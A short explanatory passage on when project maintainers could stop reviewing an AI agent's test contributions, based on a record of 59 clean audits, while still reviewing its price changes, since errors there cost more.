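The postage maintainers could eventually do the same with the agent's tests. After 59 clean audits, a rate of bad tests above about 5% would be implausible, and a bad test is easy to delete, so they might reasonably stop reviewing each test before it merges. The same record would not justify merging price changes automatically, because a 5% bad rate could mean that one in twenty changes sets a wrong price.
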